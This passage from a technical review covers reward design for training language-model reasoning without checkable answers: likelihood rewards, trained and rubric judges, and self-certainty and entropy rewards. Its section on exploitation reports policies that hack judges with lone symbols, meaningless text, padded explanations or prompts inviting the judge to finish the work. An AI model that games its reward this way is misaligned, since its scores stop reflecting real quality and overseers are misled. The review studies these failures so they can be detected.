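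Because the scoring model is frozen, the policy can raise its reward only by writing a more useful plan, not by changing the scorer or memorising the chapters. The policy also can't drop the plan, because an empty one would bring no improvement and earn no reward.

Gurung and Lapata trained a model to plan chapters, using about 1,000 chapters from 22 recent books, then had people with creative-writing jobs compare new chapters for four other books. The readers preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to those from a fine-tuned model 90% of the time, to those written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to those written from the untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison had only 20 judgements, so the advantage over the untrained model's plans could easily be chance. The fine-tuned model was also a weak baseline because it had overfitted and often repeated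 itself.

The reward, the reduction in perplexity, had a correlation of 0.33 with readers' preferences over 60 comparisons. That makes it a useful signal, but most of what the readers liked had little to do with predicting the author's text. They almost always preferred the original chapters to the models' chapters.

### Treating ordinary text as the reference

Gurung and Lapata's novels contained no questions or answers, only text and what came next. The same idea works on any document. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before predicting the next token of an ordinary text and earns a reward if the prediction is correct. *RLP* (2025) uses a log-probability instead. The model writes a short thought $c$ before the next token $x_t$, and the reward is the improvement over a prediction made without the thought:

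$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The baseline $\bar{p}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. Training changes the weights only through the tokens of the thought, with no term for the answer.

Using a single token as the reference avoids the difficulties of long answers. The reward is not a product of many token probabilities, which could shrink toward zero, and the policy has no earlier part of the answer from which to predict the rest. A thought that doesn't help gets a reward of about zero, and one that misleads the model gets a negative reward. However, this method takes a lot of computation because the model has to write a separate thought for every token it learns from.

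## How likelihood rewards and trained judges can be exploited

A policy exploits its reward if training raises the reward while independently measured correctness stays level or falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a language model whose reward from the verifier rose as its correctness fell. Detecting this requires a second measure of correctness that is not used in training, and that measure is usually flawed too. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used another learned reward model as the ground truth.

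Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task that a program can score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why an access-control rule allows or blocks a request. Only 124,416 kinds of request are possible, so the program can work out which features of a request decide the outcome and compare them with the features the explanation cites. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against this exact score, and separately against several flawed versions of it.

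One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

A language-model judge did no harm in the same experiment, so judges don't always fail. Arunkumar and colleagues found that checkers did the most damage when they gave too much credit for something the policy could easily do. Checkers that gave too little credit did less damage for the same amount of misranking, though the size of this difference did not replicate.

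### Judges whose scores part from accuracy

*From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a judge of mathematics answers that scored better after fine-tuning but then failed when used in training. A rule-based checker marked each answer first, and the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reconsidered the answers the checker rejected. Fine-tuning the judge for this task raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

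After about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's marks for the policy's answers did not rise with it and later fell steeply. GPT-4o is also a model, but its marks closely matched those of human markers on ordinary answers. The policy had learned to get the judge's approval with a lone symbol or a long run of meaningless text. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six maths tests, compared with 55.0% for training with rules alone and 57.3% for training with the judge before fine-tuning.

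The same study tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The judge trained by Ma and colleagues, VeriFree's main rival, wrongly accepted between 4% and 29% of answers across six representative kinds, depending on the kind. A 3-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first accepted about 1% at most. When this judge supplied the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 38% of one kind.

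A policy does not always find such weaknesses. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted a bare symbol 24% of the time, yet the policy trained with it showed no sign of exploiting this, perhaps because it was too weak to discover it. Zhou and colleagues also trained successfully with Ma and colleagues' judge.

*NOVER* reports less success with that judge. After training with it, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 30.0% on general questions, barely above the 29.2% that the untrained model reached when prompted to reason. Training with *NOVER*'s own reward gave 36.6%. The policy trained with the judge had learned to sketch the first steps and invite the judge to complete the calculation, and the judge sometimes solved the problem itself and then approved the answer. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as a lenient judge, the policy gave vague answers and its score dropped to 3.8%. *NOVER*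 proposes a rival method, so there was little incentive to get the best out of these judges, but its description of the failure is specific enough to take seriously.

Judges can still be exploited when they score with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with a judge marking each response against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic marked the same responses but did not influence training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

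To see what the policy was learning, they looked at criteria the judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 iterations earlier. In medicine, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. A common mistake was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. With a stronger judge, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and did not rise over training.

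Even using the stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They sampled responses $o$ with the rubric $C$ in the prompt, then measured how much less probable the same responses were without it:

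$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right]$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The value approaches zero as what the policy writes without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it. In each of four training runs, the value correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's score, while the judge's score kept rising. A policy's log-probabilities can therefore contain information about quality that a judge misses. But training did not optimise this measure, and doing so might have made it less reliable.

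### What a policy can do to a likelihood reward

Under VeriFree, the policy never submits an answer for scoring, so tricks that earn high scores from a trained judge, such as a lone symbol or a confident tone, help only if they make the reference answer more probable.

VeriFree is also better protected against exploitation, because its expected reward equals the policy's probability of writing exactly the reference answer. The reward therefore can't rise unless exact-match accuracy on the training questions rises too. It can err only by giving correct answers too little credit, which was the less damaging kind of error in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments.

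The reward can still mislead in three ways. The policy may learn the training answers without getting better at new questions. The reference answer may be wrong or oddly worded. The trace may also make the right answer likely without supporting it, which matters to anyone who wants to check the reasoning.

Guessing early does not raise the average reward under VeriFree. Suppose the policy assigns equal probability to three answers, one of which is correct. If the trace commits to one at random, the reference answer might have a probability of 0.98 when the guess is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, for an average reward of 0.33. A trace that lists all three without choosing also gets 0.33. But training still reinforces the lucky guesses, and after enough passes through the data the policy could learn to open its trace with the memorised answer.

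Under the log-probability reward, committing to an answer at random earns −3.08 on average, while listing all three earns −1.10. The reward therefore discourages blind guesses but encourages traces that keep several options open. This is reasonable if the policy is unsure, but it also means a trace can earn more by mentioning plausible answers than by choosing one.

The mean token probability is easier to raise without improving the answer than the product of the token probabilities is. For the reference "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", a trace that uses the wrong method might give the two numbers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4, and the units and comma 0.6 each, for a mean of 0.44. If the policy learns to end its traces in the dataset's usual format, the units and comma might rise to 0.95, which raises the mean to 0.65 although the chemistry is no better. The product is below 0.01 in both cases.

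*Direct Reasoning Optimization* reports a case in which a likelihood reward scored the worse of two reasoning traces higher. The task was to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one trace, the model correctly noticed that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, with a minor omission. In the other, it gave up. The summed log-probability of the reference tokens was higher for the second trace, largely because of a single token, the digit "2". In the long reference answers studied, typically only 2–3% of tokens depended much on the reasoning, so noise in the rest could easily decide the ranking.

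On the same task, sometimes no response in a group made a meaningful revision. The rewards still differed slightly, GRPO scaled these differences up into full-sized advantages, and the model eventually collapsed. To fix this, a copy of the model wrote yes-or-no criteria for each question, and groups whose responses did not meet enough of them were rejected. This needs no separate judge model, but it reintroduces judging into a method meant to work from likelihood alone.

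CER, the reward from Xiao and colleagues, also brings the policy's answer back into the scoring. CER depends on varied traces, so their variety would be worth tracking during training. A policy that is losing variety might keep a high reward on questions where it often gives the reference answer but sometimes a wrong one.

### A scorer that changes during training

Since the policy computes the reward, every update can change both the traces and how they are scored. The same trace might receive a reward of 0.3 early in training and 0.6 later because the policy has learned the reference answer or become more confident in general. Subtracting the group's average removes any change that affects all traces equally, so the direction of the update may still be sensible. But a rising reward curve is poor evidence that the traces have improved. Scoring the same saved traces with the old and new weights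 would show how much of the rise comes from the scorer.

The garbled, runaway traces and the one-keyword traces in *NOVER*'s runs with fewer safeguards are the most direct evidence of exploitation under a likelihood reward. *NOVER* attributes them to a mismatch between the policy and the copy of it used for scoring. Updating the copy regularly helped a lot, but traces still occasionally grew out of control without the other safeguards.

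The experiment shows that a likelihood reward without a trained judge can lead to the same kind of gibberish that the judge wrongly rewarded in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. It does not show that the reward rose while correctness fell, because the developers tracked response length during these failures and did not plot the reward against accuracy.

It is unclear whether freezing the scorer is safer than updating it during training. Freezing it, as Gurung and Lapata did for their story planner, keeps the scale of the scores fixed but makes the scorer more like a separate judge. The policy then has all of training to find text that the frozen model happens to score highly.

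### Does log-probability training reward flawed reasoning?

Zhou and colleagues object that LaTRO and JEPO can train a policy to answer 6 after a trace ending in 7 apples, which would teach it to disregard its reasoning. Their objection is based on a thought experiment, and they present the harm as a hypothesis.

The arithmetic supports part of the argument. Suppose the reference answer, 6, has a probability of 0.9 after each of three traces that end in 6, and 0.01 after the flawed trace. The plain log reward trains the policy to write 6 after the flawed trace with a weight of 1, a hundred times VeriFree's weight of 0.01. It also discourages the flawed trace itself more strongly, but only by about five times, with an RLOO advantage of −4.50 against VeriFree's −0.89.

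Later experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest the predicted harm is small, at least in mathematics. Their plain log reward has the same fixed weight of 1, yet models trained with it came within a point of the greedy accuracy of those trained with the probability reward in all four comparisons with 32 traces per question. A policy that had learned to ignore its traces should have done about as badly as one trained without them, but on MATH, Qwen reached 56.8% with the log reward and 18.3% after fine-tuning without traces.

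A weaker form of the concern still holds. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the average log-probability of the reference answer after a single trace, then averaged the answer's probability over 32 traces before taking the log. The two figures differ greatly when some traces make the answer much more likely than others do.

| Reward (Llama, MATH) | One trace | 32 traces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
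| Probability | −1.97 | −1.32 | 0.65 |
| Log-probability | −0.79 | −0.68 | 0.11 |

After log-probability training, the answer depends less on which trace the policy wrote. We would expect this if the policy had learned to leave some probability on 6 even after its reasoning reached 7. This is a fault if the trace is supposed to explain the answer, but it is desirable if the probabilities are supposed to allow for mistakes in the reasoning.

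These experiments covered mathematics and models with 3 billion parameters, and did not include LaTRO. They also do not explain why JEPO's traces collapsed on general questions in Zhou and colleagues' run.

### Leaked answers, unsupported traces and wrong references

Few studies have measured these problems directly under likelihood rewards, but related work offers ways to do so. One is to check how early a trace states the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a trace "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning. The study compared student models trained on traces written with access to the answer against students trained on traces written without it. On MATH-500, 45% to 49% of the first group's own traces were answer-first, compared with about 36% of the second group's,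 and the first group scored worse.

VeriFree and RLPR are less exposed to this leak because the policy writes its trace without seeing the reference answer. The policy could state the answer early only by guessing, solving the problem quickly or remembering it from earlier training. P2S is more exposed because it scores traces against solutions that the policy wrote while seeing the answer. Counting how many traces open with the answer, before and after training, would be an easy way to check all these methods for the leak.

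In RLPR, Yu and colleagues partly guard against memorised answers by subtracting the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning. If the current policy computes that score, it will also rise as the policy memorises the answer, so a reasoning trace will get little reward. The subtraction does not address traces that reach an unfamiliar answer through flawed reasoning.

Perplexity alone can't distinguish good reasoning from a leaked answer, because either can suddenly raise the answer's probability. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains one model to rewrite questions so that another can solve them. It penalises a rewrite that lowers the answer's perplexity too far, because the rewrite has probably leaked the answer. Likelihood rewards give their highest scores to such large drops in perplexity. The two approaches are consistent, since a reasoning trace is supposed to lead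 to the answer and a question isn't.

Asking a different model to work out the answer from the trace might help. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a check of this kind for ordinary training on correct answers, where, according to its title, unsupported reasoning is also a problem. Likelihood rewards are therefore not the only cause of unfaithful traces, but they add a scorer that may share the policy's idiosyncratic associations. A trace can then raise the answer's probability for the policy without helping any other reader.

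Wrong reference answers harm training with every method that relies on them, including rule checkers and judges that compare answers with the reference, but the amount of harm depends partly on the reward. When a wrong reference is improbable after sound reasoning, VeriFree gives it very little weight in training, while the plain log reward gives it full weight. Zhou and colleagues removed noisy questions before training, so their results don't show how well VeriFree works with wrong references.

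The paper reports something close to the test for exploitation. During training of the 8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.82 with the average probability it gave to the reference answers. A program marked the MMLU-Pro answers, so the policy could not raise its accuracy by becoming more confident. The correlation is good evidence that the reward did not diverge far from ability during the run. It is weaker evidence that the two were closely linked, because any two quantities that rise over the same training run will be correlated, and the correlation could still be 0.82 if they diverged late in the run.

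A policy that improves on held-out questions probably hasn't just memorised its training answers. Its gains over policies trained with the rule checker or the judge also can't come entirely from learning the answer format, since those policies learn it too. But a correct final answer is only weak evidence that the trace supports it, and multiple-choice tests can't show whether a policy has become less clear or detailed by adopting the wording of its references.

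### What developers have disclosed

For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek used learned reward models in R1 and votes over the model's own judgements in V3. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI describe weak judges as a common practical choice for rubric-based training, partly because strong ones cost much more to run.

Researchers at large companies have also tested likelihood rewards, though mostly on small models. Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran their experiments at Meta, and *Direct Reasoning Optimization* came from Microsoft. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a project with the LongCat team at the Chinese technology company Meituan, applied a likelihood reward to creative writing. Its experiments mainly used models with 8 billion parameters, plus one with 32 billion.

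OPERA combines two scores. The first ranks the responses to a prompt by how probable they make a reference text, taking both the trace and the finished response into account. The second counts the steps in the trace that contain a reflection word, such as "wait", and make the reference more probable by any amount. To stop the policy from writing endless reflections, Jiang and colleagues pass the count $n$ through $\tanh(n/\tau)$, which flattens as the count grows. If $\tau$ were 5, five successful reflections would earn 0.76 and ten 0.96.

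The cap limits this form of exploitation but doesn't remove it. If a pointless "wait" moves the probability up or down at random, about half of such steps will count as successes. Each success also counts the same no matter how much it helped, so the policy could get more reward by splitting one useful thought into several small ones.

The Llama model's average score on tests of writing and mathematics rose from 18.5 to 41.0. But the model was first trained on 20,000 reasoning traces that a larger model helped to generate, and language models graded the writing. The result shows that the whole procedure works well by those graders' standards. Checking whether the likelihood reward tracked quality throughout training would require an independent measure of quality during training.

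These research projects do not show that any developer has trained a flagship model with a likelihood reward. Most public evidence for likelihood rewards comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the experience with judges is a reason for caution about larger models. A stronger policy may find weaknesses that a small one missed, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests for the judge it used without further training.

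## Rewarding self-certainty and low entropy without reference answers

Confidence rewards need only the training questions, without the reference answers that likelihood rewards require. Making confident outputs more likely can help only if the policy is right more often when it is confident. In May 2025, three research groups released methods built on that assumption, and two reported results close to those from training with correct answers.

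### Three ways to measure confidence

Write $p_t$ for the policy's distribution over its vocabulary $V$ just before it writes token $y_t$, and $T$ for the number of tokens in the whole output, reasoning included. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad r_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

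The first is self-certainty, which measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$. The second is negative token-level entropy, which measures how concentrated each distribution is, regardless of which token the policy picked. The third is the log-probability of the sequence the policy wrote. The average of $\log p_t(y_t)$ over the tokens the policy might pick is $-H(p_t)$, so the third reward is a noisier estimate of the second, apart from the division by length.

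Self-certainty behaves differently from entropy, as its expanded form for a single token shows:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\log |V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \log p_t(v)$$

Self-certainty depends only on the policy's average log-probability over the vocabulary, which weights every word equally, however unlikely the policy is to use it.

| Probabilities of the four words | Self-certainty | Entropy |
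|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 |

The first distribution is much more confident by entropy. Self-certainty is higher for the second, an even split between two words, because it mainly rewards giving the other words very low probability. Cutting one of the 0.001 probabilities to 0.0001 would add another 0.58 to self-certainty and lower the entropy by less than 0.01. A real vocabulary has around 150,000 tokens, so the token the policy writes contributes almost nothing directly to self-certainty.

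Rewarding certainty makes sense when the model's two most likely next words are "so" and "thus", since the choice between them doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes less sense when they are "enforceable" and "unenforceable", which have opposite meanings.

Whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens also affects output length. The sum falls with every extra token, which favours short outputs, while the average rises if the policy adds easily predicted text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, and training failed each time, with outputs shrinking under the sum and growing too long under the average.

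### Self-certainty in place of correctness

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each update used 128 problems with seven outputs per problem and a KL penalty of 0.005. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same settings but rewarded correct answers instead. In Intuitor, the current policy computes the self-certainty scores, which matters for stability.

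The table gives percentages. LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, CRUXEval-O tests predicting a program's output, and AlpacaEval measures the win rate on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Test | Base | GRPO with correct answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |
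| MMLU-Pro | 37.7 | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 3.7 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

In mathematics, Intuitor performs almost as well as training with correct answers, and the 2.4-point gap on MATH500 could be noise, since the test has only 500 questions. The programming result is more surprising, because neither model trained on any code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty rewards the whole output instead of just its ending, which encourages the model to explain itself before it answers. The trained models did begin to reason in prose before writing code, even when they were prompted to put the reasoning elsewhere.

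In larger models, however, Intuitor had no clear lead over GRPO on LiveCodeBench. It scored 19.0% to GRPO's 20.0% at 7 billion parameters, and 30.0% to 29.6% at 14 billion. At 3 billion, its lead depended on the KL penalty. Intuitor scored 8.1% without the penalty, which was below the base model, and 9.0% with a penalty of 0.0001. It scored 15.3% whether it was trained on mathematics or programming problems, so the subject seems to have made little difference, although the programming run was shorter and used a lower learning rate.

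Rewarding self-certainty hardly changed general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on MATH, and the models' MMLU-Pro scores changed by between −0.4 and +1.8 points. Training with correct answers did little better, adding between 0.1 and 2.6 points, so the small effect isn't specific to self-certainty.

MMLU-Pro was also the only test that kept its own prompt format. All the others presented the question as a chat, which the base models handled badly. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was the extreme case, answering chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and scoring 0.2% on GSM8K. After training with Intuitor, it scored 71.1%. On MMLU-Pro, with the familiar prompt, it went from 29.7% to 31.0%. A model is unlikely to learn school arithmetic from 7,500 problems without answers, so nearly all of the GSM8K gain probably came from abilities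 the model already had but could not use when prompted in chat format.

The speed of learning is further evidence for this. After only ten updates, the 3B Intuitor model scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final scores. The model trained on correct answers scored 59.6% on MATH500 after ten updates and kept improving to 63.6%.

That suggests using a confidence reward as a warm-up. One pass through the data with Intuitor followed by one with correct answers gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers. The difference is small for this test, but it is in the direction one would expect if the model learns different things from the two rewards. Averaging the two sets of advantages in a single run did not help.

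### Lower entropy as the only goal

A few days earlier, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had tested both entropy and sequence log-probability as rewards in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. Their method, EM-RL, sums over the output, whereas the entropy formula above takes an average. They also tested EM-FT, which uses no reward. It samples one output per question and adjusts the weights directly to lower the entropy at each step of that output.

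The two methods turn out to be halves of one gradient. The policy's weights affect both which outputs it writes and how uncertain it is along the way, so the gradient of the expected negative entropy has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_y\Big[-\sum_t H(p_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[-\sum_t H(p_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta H(p_t)\Big]$$

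The first term shifts the policy towards outputs where its entropy is low at most steps. EM-RL with the entropy reward uses only this term. The second term lowers the policy's entropy at whatever steps it visits, and is the only term EM-FT uses.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 maths questions and a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming questions. Every method except EM-FT used four outputs per question. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests and two programming tests.

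| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| RLOO with correct answers | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| EM-FT | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL, sequence log-probability | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL, token-level entropy | 42.9 | 27.0 |

Training with the entropy reward improves the model almost as much as training with correct answers. In mathematics, EM-FT also achieves most of this improvement, although it never compares outputs and so cannot favor better reasoning. It can only raise the probability of outputs the model was already likely to produce.

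Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement-learning run. If they measured accuracy on that set, the procedure still relied on some correct answers, and stopping the runs this way would have hidden any later decline in accuracy.

The results did not carry over to Llama. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 19.6% on the same maths tests before training, 19.9% after training with the entropy reward and 20.5% with sequence log-probability. RLOO with correct answers reached 25.6%, so the model had room to improve. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence is a poor guide to correctness in mathematics because the model lacks some useful reasoning habits before training.

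Entropy can also be lowered without training, by sharpening the model's token probabilities as it writes its answer. On the main problems of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 4.6% to 10.7%. Because the weights did not change, the gain came from abilities the model already had.

The third method, RENT, comes from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. It uses the average entropy with GRPO, and its developers applied it to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They also ran a control that the other two projects lacked, a reward given simply for putting the answer in the required format. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

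| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

RENT beats the format reward by almost five points on average, so formatting alone doesn't explain its gains. Its lead over self-certainty is less reliable, because much of that lead comes from AIME, which has only 30 questions.

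But on every test except GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions. They present this as adapting a model to a particular test, which is a legitimate use, and the training didn't use the answers. However, higher scores on those questions don't show that the model would do better on others. If a policy answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives scattered wrong answers otherwise, training on that question can raise its accuracy there to nearly 100% without teaching it anything it could use elsewhere.

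On GSM8K, the only benchmark in the experiment where the training and test questions differ, RENT's advantage over the format reward mostly disappears. The format reward did slightly better for three of the six models. RENT led by about a point or less for two others and by a wide margin only for Mistral (49.2% against 39.3%). This is weak evidence against RENT, because the Qwen and Llama models already scored between 75% and 96% on GSM8K and had limited room for improvement.

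Before training, Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested which tokens' entropy best predicted a correct answer. Entropy near the end of the output was a much better predictor than entropy at the start. The entropy of the final answer's tokens alone was a poor predictor, which fits poorly with the idea that a model's confidence in its answer indicates whether the answer is right.

### Answers in the right box

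In *No Free Lunch* (June 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined how much of the improvement is reasoning. They trained several Qwen models on MATH with each of the three rewards, all divided by length, and tracked accuracy for 80 updates.

With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 updates, then fell to 52.6% by update 40 and 45.4% by update 80. Zhang and colleagues sorted the model's answers by whether they were correct and whether they put the final answer in a box, as instructed. The counts are out of roughly 500.

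| Updates | Right, in the box | Right, not in the box | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

In the first 20 updates, the number of right answers in the box rose by 28 and the number outside it fell by 30, so the total went from 291 to 289. For this model, the whole gain on MATH500 came from putting answers it could already find in the box. After those updates, the total number of right answers began to fall.

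Presentation matters, because a model that never states its answer is of little use. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, before training with the entropy reward, works out the correct value, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens. It then raises the option of another approach and keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. After 40 updates with the entropy reward, it gives the same answer in a short derivation. This is a real improvement, arguably in judging when to stop, but not in the ability to solve the problem.

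They attribute the later decline to the model no longer re-examining its reasoning. They counted 14 words that tend to mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "but", "wait", "however" and "maybe". These fell from 0.7% to 0.3% of the words in Qwen2.5-3B's answers after 40 updates, and from 5.4% to 3.4% in Qwen3-1.7B's after 80. For example, after 80 updates with the entropy reward, Qwen3-1.7B was given a problem that asks for the remainder of a long polynomial. It reduces the polynomial correctly until it has to add 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5, then writes −5 instead of −13 and boxes the result as its answer. Before this training, the model had tested its answer with two values of $x$ and confirmed it was right, though it then ran out of space.

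The word counts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A policy trained to lower its entropy will use such words less whether or not they were useful, because they occur where several continuations are plausible. In Qwen2.5-3B, their frequency had already fallen by almost half at update 20, when accuracy peaked. In Qwen3-4B, their frequency stayed level after update 20 while accuracy on MATH500 fell by another five points.

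Some models kept improving after 20 updates. Qwen3-4B with the entropy reward rose from 59.1% to 79.8% on MATH500 by update 60, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving under self-certainty at update 80. Zhang and colleagues attribute the latter result to the model's extensive training in mathematics. Their results also differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, and the difference is unexplained. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with self-certainty and the same KL penalty, but after about 60 updates one reports 61.2% on MATH500 and the other 49.6%.

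Instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing in Zhang and colleagues' runs. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.6% on MATH500 before training, 62.1% after 20 updates with self-certainty and 49.6% after 80. To find out why, they blended the weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions in different proportions and trained each blend. Blends with an initial entropy of about 0.49 or more improved, while the blend at 0.44 and the pure instruction-tuned model at 0.38 did not. Rewarding certainty can do little for a model that is already certain and already puts its answers in the box.

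This can't be the full explanation, because other instruction-tuned models did improve. Zhao and colleagues raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH by rewarding self-certainty. RENT improved all six of its models on MATH500, though it trained them on the test questions.

### When the reward is a coin toss

Rewarding confidence might raise scores even if confidence doesn't track correctness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards gave a Qwen maths model about three quarters of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards did. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when the reward depended only on format, and even when it favoured incorrect answers. EM-RL's best-known result was a rise of 27.0 points on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare this result with random rewards, so it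 isn't clear how much of the rise came from their entropy reward.

The effect is strange because a coin-toss reward doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. The advantage of every output averages to zero, and so does the policy gradient. Any consistent improvement must have another cause, and later work has proposed several.

One explanation is that the test problems were already in the models' training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards its training was unstable, and with inverted rewards it collapsed quickly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that uninformative rewards push the model away from general reasoning and towards retrieving stored answers.

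Another possible explanation is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly alter the policy's entropy. If they lower entropy, a random reward would indirectly reward confidence. The paper's experiments used maths questions that its authors believe Qwen had not trained on, which counts against memorisation as the only cause.

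*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) may have the most telling experiment. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens. One version of the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, while the other contained only the random tokens. The outcomes differed sharply, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The proposed explanation is that the instruction alone can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce. Memorisation cannot account for the result, because random tokens give the model no cue to recall a test question.

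These explanations are compatible. Leaked test questions probably explain part of the largest gains on MATH-500 and little of the rest. The random and format-only rows in Prabhudesai and colleagues' table are nearly identical on all five tests, which suggests that random rewards do little more than improve answer formatting for an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model. Random rewards can also do harm, as when Zhao and colleagues used them to train the Qwen2.5-3B base model with chat prompts and its outputs degenerated.

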